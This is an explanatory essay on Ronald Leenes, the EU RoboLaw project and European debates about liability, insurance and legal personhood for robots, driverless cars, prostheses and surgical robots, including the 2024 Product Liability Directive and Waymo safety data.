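# Ronald Leenes on liability, responsibility and legal personhood for robots and AI

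## Who is Ronald Leenes, and what was the RoboLaw project?

Ronald Leenes (born 1964) is a professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands who studies how governments regulate new technology. He has written with other European lawyers, philosophers and engineers about who should bear the cost when a robot injures somebody. That question leads to whether a robot could one day be a legal person, an entity with its own rights and duties, like a human being or a company. It matters who signed each of the relevant texts, because Leenes wrote most of them with others, largely through an EU-funded project called RoboLaw.

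Leenes holds a chair in Regulation by Technology. The phrase points to techno-regulation, which means steering behaviour by building rules into the design of a technology. For example, a car that will not start until the driver has buckled up enforces the seat-belt rule without a police officer. According to Tilburg University, he directed its Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT) from September 2015 to February 2022. He is editor in chief of the open-access journal *Technology and Regulation*. Besides his work on robots, he has published a good deal on privacy and data protection, including a 2022 research handbook on EU data protection law that he edited with Kosta and Kamara. He says his current work concerns control in autonomous vehicles and the ways technology regulation fails.

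### A project that began with a street robot

Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, the Pisa university that led RoboLaw, traces the project to legal questions raised by DustBot, an earlier project on autonomous robots in city streets. Engineers and lawyers in Pisa had worked together on DustBot, and they began to ask how the highway code classified such a robot, whether it needed insurance and type approval, and how to settle civil liability if it did damage.

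The work began on 1 March 2012 under Erica Palmerini, a private lawyer at the Scuola. RoboLaw's *Project Description* lists an EU contribution of €1,497,966 and a planned duration of 24 months. The total budget was €1.9 million, according to an *Economist* report excerpted in Siegel's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The project ran four months longer than planned, ending on 30 June 2014 according to Tilburg University's own record of the work, *Regulating Emerging Robotic Technologies in Europe*.

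Four universities took part. Pisa supplied specialists in private law and a robotics laboratory. The University of Reading brought researchers who experiment with implants that might extend human abilities. Tilburg's themes, as listed in RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium*, included robots and liability, the legal status and agency of robots, and robot rights, so the work of Leenes's institute covered both liability and personhood from the start. The university named as the fourth partner varies with the date of the document. The Scuola names Humboldt University of Berlin, while Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, name Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. Both universities did philosophical work on human enhancement for the project.

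On 22 September 2014 the consortium released its main product, the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, a set of recommendations for European lawmakers. Two days later the results were presented to a workshop of the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs. Andrea Bertolini and Palmerini, not Leenes, wrote the paper for the workshop, which the Parliament printed in a volume by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming issues of EU law*. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, who later drafted the report behind the Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, told Weng (2016), in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she first learned of RoboLaw at this workshop and that the project's outcome "laid the cornerstone of our work".

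Different people wrote different parts of the *Guidelines*. According to the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, Tilburg studied automated cars, Pisa and Munich studied surgical robots, and Pisa alone studied prostheses and care robots. Maurice Schellekens, a colleague of Leenes at TILT, wrote the chapter on self-driving cars and took the subject further the following year in his article *Self-driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law* (2015). Bertolini wrote the chapter on prostheses.

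Leenes is listed first on the 2017 article, followed by Palmerini, Bert-Jaap Koops, Bertolini, Pericle Salvini and Federica Lucivero. The six present it as the project's main conclusions. On liability, they cite Schellekens for cars and Bertolini for artificial limbs, so the article's arguments about prosthetic hands are probably Bertolini's, with the other five agreeing. Leenes endorsed the liability arguments by signing the article, but nothing in it shows that he devised them.

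### Why the project refused a single law for robots

The researchers first surveyed the law in several countries and found no legislation specific to robots, but a great deal of general law that applied to them, including rules on product safety, liability, data protection and the disposal of electronic waste. In *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the robotics site Robohub, Bertolini argued that some existing law applies to any new machine. If somebody invented a time machine and its first passenger never came back, the passenger's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under some existing rule, because a judge may not refuse to rule on the ground that the law is unclear. Lawmakers therefore have to ask whether the rules that already apply have good effects, including on the incentives of the people who build the machine.

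That question has no general answer for "robots", which is the main reason the project wrote no general code. Bertolini pointed out that the word comes from science fiction and has no technical meaning for engineers or lawyers. It covers an automated vacuum cleaner, a prosthetic limb, a driverless car and software with no body at all. Bertolini and Palmerini told the Parliament that the differences among such things often matter more than the similarities. According to the project's final report, robotics and the law that touches it are also both too broad for anyone to conclude either that existing rules suffice or that Europe needs a *lex robotica*, a separate body of robot law. Some machines may need new, narrow rules, but for many others lawmakers can adapt existing ones.

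The researchers went case by case and chose four applications for their novelty, relevance and likely effect on society: driverless cars, robotic prostheses (with exoskeletons), surgical robots, and care robots for elderly and disabled people. Three of the four belong to healthcare, where the EU has treaty powers to act and where the team thought the social benefits were clearest. The choice also depended on which engineers the project had, since each study needed engineers who understood the machine. The team dropped drones and military robots, the latter of which had what Bertolini called "many complex political implications".

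Each chapter of the *Guidelines* follows the same order. Engineers first explain how the device works and what limits it still has. An ethical analysis comes next, followed by a legal analysis that identifies the rules that apply today, assesses whether the incentives they create are desirable, and proposes alternatives where they are not. The chapter ends with recommendations that a legislator could turn into rules for that kind of machine. The team also tested its priorities with outsiders at three meetings in Reading, Munich and Pisa. Participants included insurers, carmakers, trade unionists, surgeons who operate with robots, and associations of self-described cyborgs.

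RoboLaw gives legislators a procedure, but no finished answer, for machines outside the four groups, such as a delivery robot on a city pavement. Bertolini maintained that the procedure works for any robotic device, which is plausible, but the project had the time and staff to show this only for the four groups.

### What counts as a robot

In 2014 Bertolini saw no purpose in an all-encompassing definition of "robot", but three years later he co-authored a fairly broad one with Leenes and others. They begin cautiously, by classifying robots along five dimensions: what they consist of, how far they work without human control, what task they do, where they do it, and how they interact with people. These dimensions sort robots into kinds but do not distinguish them from other machines, such as toasters. Leenes and colleagues then consider three features that most people associate with robots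 and find an exception to each: surgical robots are not autonomous, softbots (software agents) have no physical form, and industrial robots do not look like humans.

They count a thing as a robot if it is programmable, meaning that somebody can write a behaviour into it as a programme and it can then carry that behaviour out. Both a traffic light and a driverless car qualify. The car perceives its surroundings and makes decisions while the light only changes colour at intervals, but the authors regard this as a difference of complexity, not type. The da Vinci surgical system also qualifies, even though a surgeon controls every movement, because, unlike a scalpel, it needs a programmed computer to translate the surgeon's hand movements into those of the instruments.

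The definition is so wide that it would cover most modern washing machines, and no legislator could sensibly apply a special liability rule to everything it includes. This does little harm, because the authors never use the definition to decide who pays for an accident. The breadth is useful in the liability debate because, if a traffic light is a robot, a court that classifies a machine as a robot still doesn't know whether the machine could be held responsible for its own conduct.

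The authors define "regulation" more strictly, as the intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people or other entities with the legal capacity to act. Robots have no such capacity, so lawmakers cannot regulate them in this sense. The authors therefore prefer "robotics regulation" to "regulating robots", because its targets are the people who design, build or work with the machines. They add that robots might acquire legal capacity "somewhere in the longer term". A footnote also refers to an earlier article by Leenes and Lucivero, who argued that rules can reach robots indirectly, through their design. An engineer who programmes a delivery robot to stop at every kerb has put a traffic rule into the machine, but the duty to do so remains the engineer's.

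### Whom could an injured pedestrian sue?

Suppose such a robot is carrying a parcel along a pavement when it swerves and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. A courier company owns the robot, a manufacturer built it, and an employee of the courier watches a dozen of these robots from a control room. The pedestrian wants somebody to pay for the treatment and the lost wages.

The oldest route is fault liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by one's own careless or wrongful conduct. The pedestrian can sue anyone whose carelessness led to the accident. Perhaps the courier ignored reports of a loose wheel, or the employee saw the robot veer and failed to press the stop button. The pedestrian has to prove the injury, the carelessness and the link between them, and loses if everyone involved took reasonable care. According to CORDIS, the test is whether the person could have foreseen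 and avoided what the robot did. That can be hard to show when nobody was steering the machine. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a chapter on the history and future of legal personality, describes the difficulty as one of causation, because the traditional doctrine of negligence, the common-law form of fault liability, presumes a chain of human causes.

The same pedestrian is in a much better position under strict liability, which is the duty to pay for harm whether or not one was careless. The usual defendant is the person who owns or keeps the thing that did the harm. The pedestrian must prove the injury and that the robot caused it, and the courier cannot avoid liability by showing that it serviced the robot every week. But strict liability applies only where the law provides for it. Some legal systems apply it to dangerous objects, and a court might treat the robot as one, or it might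 decide that a knee-high parcel carrier moving at walking pace is not dangerous.

Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, without proof of carelessness. In the EU it dates from Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, the version that Leenes and colleagues discuss. The EU revised it in 2024 as Directive 2024/2853. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), a proposal for classifying robots and AI agents, cites the new directive alongside the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The pedestrian has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link. A product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a camera that fails in low sun would probably count.

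Lawyers commonly class product liability as a kind of strict liability, and Leenes and colleagues do the same, though they call its standard "objective or semi-objective". That qualification is fair, because the pedestrian need not show that the manufacturer was careless but must still show that the robot was defective, and the fact that it swerved may not be enough. The cause could lie in the hardware, in software that has changed through learning, in a sensor, or in a dog that ran across the pavement, and CORDIS notes that such a combination of factors makes it hard to trace damage back to anyone. Hiring an expert who can read the robot's logs may cost more than the pedestrian would recover for the injured wrist. The pedestrian can sue the courier for carelessness and the manufacturer for a defect at the same time, and a sensible lawyer would consider both.

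None of these rules allows a claim against the robot itself. The RoboLaw researchers found that robots had no legal personality in any jurisdiction they studied. Lawyers there treated robots as tools, and the consequences of their actions fell on human beings. A legislature could give robots legal personality, as legislatures once did for companies. There would need to be a register so that a claimant could identify which robot caused the harm, a way for the robot to own property, and someone to represent it in court.

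Legal personhood would let the pedestrian sue the robot itself. The legislature would still have to choose between fault-based and strict liability for the robot, just as it does for people and companies, and that choice would determine what the pedestrian has to prove. A robot that owns nothing also cannot pay for a broken wrist, so somebody would first have to fund or insure it, most likely the courier or the manufacturer, whom the pedestrian could have sued anyway.

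## Does a robot's autonomy call for new liability rules?

Leenes and colleagues reject the argument, common among lawyers, that liability law fails for autonomous machines because their makers can neither foresee nor fully control what the machines do. They think lawmakers may need to change the rules for some robots, but only because society would benefit from those robots and the present rules may deter companies from building them.

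### Three meanings of "autonomous"

The point about autonomy comes from earlier work by Bertolini, one of the six. *Robots as Products* (2013) distinguished three things that people may mean when they call a robot autonomous. The first is that it is self-aware and has free will, which would make it a moral agent. Bertolini accepted that such a machine would force lawmakers to rethink liability. The second is that it can cope with its surroundings without constant supervision, and the third is that it can learn from experience. He thought that neither of these last two abilities justified new rules, because a robot that learns is still running a program or using a freedom that its producer gave it.

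Suppose the parcel robot hits the pedestrian because it has learned to save time by cutting corners close to the wall. No engineer programmed that behaviour and nobody at the courier company taught it, but the manufacturer chose to sell a machine that adjusts its own routes and decided how far it could adjust them. Bertolini therefore considers the robot a product like any other, to which product liability applies.

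He added that the existing rules are elastic enough to handle surprises, partly through the development risk defence. This defence lets a producer escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. It makes the law flexible, but when it succeeds, the pedestrian has to pay for the broken wrist.

### Separating safety from compensation

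Leenes and colleagues judge a liability rule by two functions. It should make companies take care before any accident, because they know they will have to pay for the harm they cause, and it should compensate the victim afterward. An ordinary lawsuit serves both functions with one payment. If a robot hits a pedestrian because its camera failed, the manufacturer's money covers the pedestrian's treatment, and the prospect of having to pay gave the manufacturer a reason to test the camera properly.

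The authors doubt that strict liability makes producers much more careful. Their theoretical argument comes from Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Suppose a better camera would cost the manufacturer €1 million and prevent €3 million of injuries. Leaving it out would be careless, so the manufacturer would have to pay for those injuries even under fault liability, and it therefore fits the camera. If the camera costs €5 million, the manufacturer will leave it out under either rule, since paying for the injuries is cheaper. Strict liability only makes the company pay the €3 million, and it buys insurance against that. The argument assumes that courts can tell which precautions were worth their cost. If few people outside the company understand the machine, a court may well miss the carelessness, and then strict liability does give the manufacturer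 an extra reason to fit the €1 million camera.

The authors also worry about a chilling effect, in which liability costs that producers cannot predict discourage useful innovation. A company can add a known cost to its price, but it may abandon a product whose accidents it cannot estimate. New products are especially vulnerable. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* points out that a new product may be safer than the one it replaces and still pose new kinds of risk. A parcel robot, for example, might injure fewer people than a delivery van but injure some of them in ways a van would not. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly than familiar ones, they discourage the safer product. Cato is a libertarian think tank and generally sceptical of product liability lawsuits, but its argument here is plausible.

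Leenes and colleagues also argue that if one country's rules drive its robot makers out of business, foreign companies will probably develop the machines anyway and later sell them there. The strict country would then have robots built to foreign safety standards and would have lost its influence over their design.

The authors propose using different rules for the two functions. Regulators would set demanding technical standards that a robot must meet before it goes on sale, so producers would know in advance how much they have to spend on safety. Compensation would come from rules mainly meant to spread the cost of accidents across many people. For the parcel robot, a standard might require it to stop whenever its camera fails, while an insurer or a public fund pays the pedestrian regardless of who was at fault. The authors state that they do not want society to accept more risk. The details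 would vary with the machine. They suggest insurance for driverless cars and perhaps a liability exemption for prostheses.

Lawmakers also need to know which robots deserve such treatment. The authors argue that the rules should change because of the robots' "social desirability, which requires an actively assumed policy decision". A robot that delivers parcels and one that feeds a paralysed person might be equally autonomous, yet a legislature could relieve only the second one's maker of liability. The authors want constitutional values and the protection of individuals to guide the choice. They make it clear that legislators should decide openly, but less clear what they should decide, because they do not explain how to measure desirability or what to do when people disagree about it.

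### Evidence from American lawsuits

The claim that product liability does little for safety rests largely on one American article. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) drew on earlier studies to weigh its benefits against its costs. They counted only what liability adds to protections that people already have. Customers stop buying dangerous brands, regulators impose safety rules, and insurers pay many victims' bills whether or not anybody sues. For each of the widely sold products that researchers had studied, product liability had brought no measurable increase in safety. For every dollar that victims received, the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal costs.

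Polinsky and Shavell's conclusions fit robots less well than the RoboLaw authors suggest. Polinsky and Shavell are most sceptical about liability for widely sold products such as cars and medicines, whose faults buyers and regulators soon notice. They think liability is more likely to be worthwhile for products that sell in small numbers, as most new robots do at first. They also find a stronger case for liability towards strangers, such as fishermen whose waters an oil spill has polluted. The pedestrian is also a stranger, who never bought the robot and so cannot punish the manufacturer by switching brands.

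The American setting also matters. Polinsky and Shavell's figures imply that Americans filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006, whereas Leenes and colleagues note that people in many EU countries rarely bring such claims. The two economists also deliberately leave fairness out of their calculation, which fits poorly with a proposal that puts constitutional values first. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) contested their thesis in the same journal, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, and Polinsky and Shavell replied.

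### Evidence from small aircraft

The authors illustrate the chilling effect with the makers of small private planes, an industry that nearly disappeared. From the 1970s onwards, Americans brought many lawsuits against these manufacturers, often over aircraft that were decades old. Cessna and Beech, two of the largest, stopped building such planes. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which freed manufacturers from product liability claims over an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once it was 18 years old. Both companies soon resumed production.

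Nelson and Drews (2008) give the strongest numbers in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, which the RoboLaw authors do not cite here. They report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and say this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying old planes instead, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% over the years 1981–2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If this is right, a rule meant to protect people made flying more dangerous. But the United States also went through a deep recession in the early 1980s, so liability may not account for the whole collapse in sales.

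RoboLaw cites a different paper, Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), which asked whether owners and pilots become more careful when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. In the 2008 working paper version, Helland and Tabarrok model an accident that causes a loss L, of which the manufacturer bears a share s and the owner the rest. The manufacturer then takes care as though an accident cost sL, and the owner as though it cost (1 − s)L. No division of the loss gives both of them a reason to take all of it into account. If the manufacturer pays everything (s = 1), it takes the right amount of care but the owner takes too little, and if the owner pays everything (s = 0), the reverse happens.

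A change in the law normally alters both parties' behaviour at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. The 1994 Act made it possible to separate them. Planes of the same model share the same safety features, and a manufacturer can do little about a plane it built 18 years ago. So if accidents become rarer when planes pass that age, the cause must be the behaviour of the people who own and fly them. Helland and Tabarrok assembled records of more than 210,000 aircraft for 1982–2003 and drew a sample of 20,000. Because accidents are rare, they chose the sample so that half the planes had had one, then weighted the results to restore the true proportion of 13%.

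The end of the manufacturer's liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Much of the drop came from owners flying the exempt planes somewhat less often and somewhat less at night. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

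Leenes and colleagues draw more from this result than it can support. In a footnote they infer from the fall in accidents that manufacturers' investment in safety did not appear to decline after 1994. But Helland and Tabarrok designed their study to hold that investment constant, so it cannot show whether Cessna took less care over its new planes. The Act left manufacturers liable for a new plane's first 18 years anyway, which is longer than many robots will last. The footnote also places the lawsuits in "commercial aviation", but they concerned general aviation, which excludes the airlines.

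### What small planes can tell us about robots

The aircraft makers' troubles came largely from planes they had already sold. The three main companies had been building planes since around 1930, and before 1994 an owner could sue over any of them. A robotics start-up has no old fleet. It fears accidents that nobody can yet predict, and an 18-year cut-off on lawsuits would not ease that fear. The case of small planes shows that liability costs can shrink an established industry, which makes a chilling effect on robots more believable, but it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

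The two kinds of machine also differ in how much their users can do to prevent accidents. A pilot can check the fuel, wait for better weather or stay at home, while a passenger in a car without a steering wheel can do very little. Helland and Tabarrok say that moral hazard will not matter for products whose users have few effective ways to control accidents. As a machine needs less from its user, society gains less by shifting the loss to the user, and preventing accidents depends more on the manufacturer's care.

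Autonomy therefore matters more to the choice of liability rule than the RoboLaw authors allow. Bertolini is right that it does not turn a parcel robot into a new kind of defendant, but it does change who can prevent the accident, and a rule meant to encourage care should put pressure on that person or company. The RoboLaw authors leave some room for this when they write that distinctions among robots should not rest "entirely or mainly" on technical considerations, but they do not develop the point.

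### Who chooses the desirable robots?

One objection to the authors' criterion is that governments are bad at predicting which technologies will succeed. A legislature that exempts one kind of robot from liability may be favouring a useless technology over a better one. The authors accept that their view has governments choosing which technologies to favour. Their best defence is that existing rules already favour some products over others, and that legislators should examine those effects instead of relying on "general assumptions and unverified considerations". Bertolini argued in 2013 that regulation can foster innovation where the market fails, and cited a 2008 South Korean law that promotes the development and distribution of intelligent robots. But supporting an industry with public money does not affect victims' rights, whereas a liability exemption takes a claim away from people who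 may be badly hurt. Any exemption should therefore be conditional on the alternative compensation scheme, which the authors mention only as a possibility.

Companies will also lobby to have their own product declared desirable. In *Regulating the new*, a later book that he wrote alone, Leenes (2026) recalls that Google's self-driving car programme urged the US Congress in 2016 to adopt a single national framework, and that Uber wanted states to regulate ride-hailing. He remarks that such companies want regulation "to their advantage". He also warns that some supposed gaps in the law exist only because somebody has described the facts misleadingly to influence the debate. This matters for the chilling effect because the companies that would benefit from an exemption are also the best source of information on how much liability deters them.

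A third worry is that producers who no longer fear lawsuits will take less care. The authors would answer that technical standards keep products safe. Standards suit known dangers, such as a camera that fails in low sun. For a new machine, though, regulators have to write them before anyone knows how it will go wrong, and the manufacturer usually knows more than they do. The threat of liability gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers and to fix them after the sale. Unlike the maker of a 20-year-old Cessna, a robot maker can often do that with a software update. Fully separating safety from compensation would remove that incentive unless something replaced it, such as higher insurance premiums for models with bad records.

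### First find the gap

*Regulating the new* covers technology in general, but it addresses the same question of when a new machine justifies new law. Leenes wrote it for his students at Tilburg and organised it around a model of the stages a regulator should go through. The regulator studies the technology in its social setting, works out what the problem is and for whom, and then checks what existing law can do about it. The regulator considers whether intervention is justified, and what form it should take, only if existing law leaves a gap or has undesirable effects. Leenes devotes one chapter to finding gaps and another to justifications for intervening.

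In the 2017 joint article, the six authors complained that people call for new law as a "knee-jerk reaction", without exploring the actual state of the technology and the law. Leenes repeats the complaint in the 2026 book in almost the same words, so he still holds this part of the joint position himself. He adds that law goes back at least to Roman times, and that contract and tort (the law on compensation for harm) have coped with major changes in society. He therefore asks why any new technology should require new regulation.

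In the book's opening chapter, Leenes argues that the presence of technology never justifies regulation in itself. Societies also regulate cattle and viruses, which cause harm without technology. The grounds he lists for regulating are market failure, harm to rights, risk, justice, solidarity and the wish for democratic control. This is close to the 2017 view that autonomy alone is no reason to change the rules, though the list does not include "social desirability" under that name.

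Leenes does, however, think a technology's features can help regulators find gaps in the law. He suggests that what matters about a self-driving vehicle is perhaps its lack of a driver in the traditional sense, rather than its brand, colour or number of wheels. A regulator can then look for gaps in every rule that assumes there is a driver, including the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. On this view, autonomy still does not justify a new rule, but regulators can use it to identify which old ones need checking. This position is more useful than the one in the joint article.

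### What the EU has done instead

EU lawmakers have since rewritten the product liability rules without following the RoboLaw proposal. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Each member state must write the new rules into national law. According to an abstract by Davronbek Abdugaffarov on the blog Private Law Theory, the German government sent its bill to parliament in February 2026, and the bill for the first time defines software and AI systems as products.

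The new directive applies the ordinary test for a defect to learning machines. When a court assesses whether a product is safe enough, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. If the parcel robot taught itself to cut corners, the pedestrian can argue that it was defective because it was able to learn this. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The directive supports Bertolini's view that a robot is a product, but it also makes a robot's capacity to learn an explicit factor in liability.

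The pedestrian's case also becomes easier to prove. Once the pedestrian has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule or obviously malfunctioned. It can also relieve a claimant of part of the burden of proof where the technology is too complex to explain. The manufacturer can still use the development risk defence, although member states may restrict it.

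So the EU still expects a single lawsuit both to encourage care and to compensate victims. It has strengthened the link between safety standards and compensation, which RoboLaw favoured loosening, and it makes no exception for robots that society especially wants. Producers face more claims than before, which is a concern if liability has a strong chilling effect. Victims may also gain less than they hope. De Boiscuille (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, concludes that the regime is broader in scope but still limited in its ability to secure effective compensation. Whether it deals adequately with AI is one of the open questions in an essay collection that the Austrian Academy of Sciences announced in April 2026.

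The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a person's carelessness had led to what the AI did. The proposal never became law, and Mondaq's *Who's Liable When AI Takes the Wheel?* dates its withdrawal to early 2025. A pedestrian who blames the employee in the courier's control room rather than the manufacturer therefore still has to rely on national fault rules and provide whatever proof they require.

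## How would the rules differ for cars, artificial limbs and surgical robots?

The RoboLaw proposals include insurance for driverless cars, a liability exemption for makers of artificial limbs, and training requirements for surgeons who operate with robots. They differ largely because the machines vary in how predictable their accidents are and how much the user can do to prevent them.

### Why a carmaker might wait too long

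Leenes and colleagues expect that the makers of a mature driverless car will trust it enough to accept liability for its crashes. They worry about the years before that, because the car has to cope with traffic rules, other vehicles and pedestrians who may ignore those rules. A company that must pay for every mistake may find the risk too large and uncertain to develop the car.

Schellekens, whose work they draw on for cars, explains how the law could delay automated cars. He distinguishes two levels of safety. At the lower level, automated cars have fewer and less severe accidents on average than cars with human drivers. At the higher level, they avoid every accident that the best human driver would have avoided. Society gains as soon as cars reach the lower level, but a court considering a single crash cannot easily apply an average, and may well ask whether a good driver would have avoided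 that crash.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that human drivers kill 100 people a year in a region and automated cars would kill 60, including ten whom a good human driver would not have killed. The switch would save 40 lives, but the cars' maker could expect to lose ten lawsuits. The maker may therefore hold the cars back until they drive as well as a good human. Schellekens calls this delay the chilling effect of liability law, though he attributes it partly to fear of bad publicity, which a new liability rule would not remove.

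### How insurance changes the risk

An invented example shows why uncertainty matters. A company has 100,000 driverless cars on the road. They cause 50 injury crashes a year, and each crash costs €200,000 in compensation, which comes to €10 million a year, or €100 per car. If the cars are new and the number of crashes could be anything from 20 to 200, the yearly cost could be anything from €4 million to €40 million, or €40 to €400 per car.

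If the company knew the cost would be €400, it could add that to the price and see whether people still bought the car. Without knowing the cost, it cannot set a sensible price. If it charges enough for 50 crashes and 200 happen, it loses €30 million in a year. A high average cost also hurts sales, but the company can plan for it. The company also sells each car only once, and over ten years on the road the cost per car could be anywhere from €400 to €4,000.

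Under compulsory third-party insurance, the owner pays a yearly premium and the insurer compensates the victim. *On Robots and Insurance* (Bertolini et al., 2016) describes insurance as a way to turn an uncertain later cost into a known one. The insurer takes on the uncertainty, but it can adjust the premium each year based on the number of crashes, whereas a manufacturer cannot charge customers more for cars it has already sold.

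Much then depends on whether the insurer can reclaim the money from the manufacturer. Suppose a faulty camera causes a crash and the insurer pays an injured cyclist €200,000. Schellekens would let the insurer sue the manufacturer for that sum, so that manufacturers still have a reason to build safe cars. But if insurers did this after every crash, the manufacturer would again face a cost of €40 to €400 per car, plus legal fees.

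Schellekens hopes that insurers will sue makers of substandard cars and leave careful ones alone, because insurers benefit when accidents become rarer. He admits that this is not guaranteed, and that insurers in an uncompetitive market may not mind accidents, because they can raise premiums. Even in a competitive market, an insurer that wins its €200,000 back keeps all of it, but shares the benefits of encouraging a careful carmaker with its rivals. I would therefore expect more lawsuits than he does.

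Bertolini was less hopeful too. In the volume by Heusel and colleagues, he told the European Parliament that letting insurers reclaim the money would leave most of the chilling effect in place. He suggested exempting the manufacturer whenever an independent technical body had certified the car. The insurer would then bear the uncertainty and spread it across its customers. The 2017 article says only that insurance may make up for the shortcomings of the existing rules on cars, possibly after further analysis, and does not choose between the two men's views. Leenes has therefore endorsed insurance in principle but no particular rule on reclaiming the money.

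Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. Morachioli and colleagues point out that an insurer without accident data cannot calculate a premium and will probably refuse. When the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna tested DustCart, a rubbish-collecting robot, in the village of Peccioli in 2010, it obtained extra cover, but the insurer did not base the price on a precise estimate of the risk. Morachioli and colleagues consider such a contract hazardous for both sides and unsuitable for a product on general sale. Schellekens thinks this problem is smaller for cars, because manufacturers introduce automated features one at a time, so insurers can collect data along the way.

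### Who pays under national law?

Schellekens found that European countries already have different rules on who pays after a traffic accident. British law traditionally required the victim to show that the driver was at fault. German law presumes that the driver was at fault and also makes the vehicle's registered holder strictly liable. A French law of 1985 makes the driver or keeper liable for accidents involving the vehicle. In the Netherlands, the holder is liable to pedestrians and cyclists in nearly all cases, but this rule does not cover a collision between two cars.

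Rules based on a driver's fault work badly when nobody is driving. Holder liability avoids this problem because it applies whether a person or a computer was in control. However, it does not normally cover the holder's own injuries, so an owner injured when the car drives itself into a tree needs separate insurance or has to sue the manufacturer.

Sweden's system also covers that owner. People in a vehicle claim from that vehicle's insurer, pedestrians claim from the insurer of the vehicle that hit them, and nobody has to establish liability first. Schellekens thinks other countries should seriously consider this model. He warns, however, that it could be expensive if they applied it only to automated cars, because claims would be easier to make and few countries have social insurance as generous as Sweden's to absorb part of the cost.

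Great Britain has since chosen a system in which the insurer pays first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, including those inside. The injured do not have to prove a defect or anybody's carelessness. The insurer can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, a rule closer to Schellekens's proposal than to Bertolini's. It may refuse to pay an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update obviously critical to safety. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves.

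### Does insurance make cars any safer?

One objection to all these schemes is that insurance spreads the cost of crashes without preventing them. The 2017 paper answers that technical standards, not insurance, would keep the cars safe. Bertolini adds that companies want to protect their reputations.

Schellekens doubted that standards were ready for this task. In 2015, certification authorities could not yet specify what an automated car had to do to be roadworthy. The British government had chosen a code of practice for road tests because writing certification rules would take too long. This is a good reason to let insurers sue manufacturers, at least until regulators know what to require.

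Premiums can also encourage safety if insurers set them separately for each model. In the invented example, a model with 20 crashes a year would cost €40 to insure and one with 200 would cost €400, a difference buyers would notice. But Morachioli and colleagues argue that requiring owners to buy the insurance may be unjustified once a car is fully autonomous, because only the producer can then influence how it drives. Even if the producer paid, owners would probably bear much of the cost through the price of the car, so the stronger reason to charge the producer is that it can fix the software.

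### Has liability held driverless cars back?

Carmakers at least claimed to be less afraid of liability than the theory suggests. Schellekens reports that a representative of a major manufacturer told a RoboLaw meeting in Munich in October 2013 that the company would assume complete liability when necessary. Two years later, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept "full liability whenever one of its cars is in autonomous mode". Leenes and colleagues cite this as a sign that producers were already taking up the challenge. Self-driving cars were not yet on the market, so the promise exposed Volvo to little liability at the time.

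Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is a better test because it carries paying passengers without a driver, on hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, over about 271 million driverless miles, the company counted 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies that about 185 still happened. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

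Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. They studied about 50 million miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

If the 185 crashes were independent of one another, chance alone would make the underlying rate uncertain by only about 15% either way. In the invented example, an insurer could use such data to narrow the range from €40–€400 per car to roughly €85–€115.

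The real range is wider for two reasons. First, results vary by place. The institute found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Second, Waymo's cars share their software, so one flaw can affect many of them. An update that made the cars misjudge roadworks, for example, could cause crashes in several cities at once. An insurer that covers 100,000 human drivers does not face this risk, because they will not all start making the same mistake on the same day.

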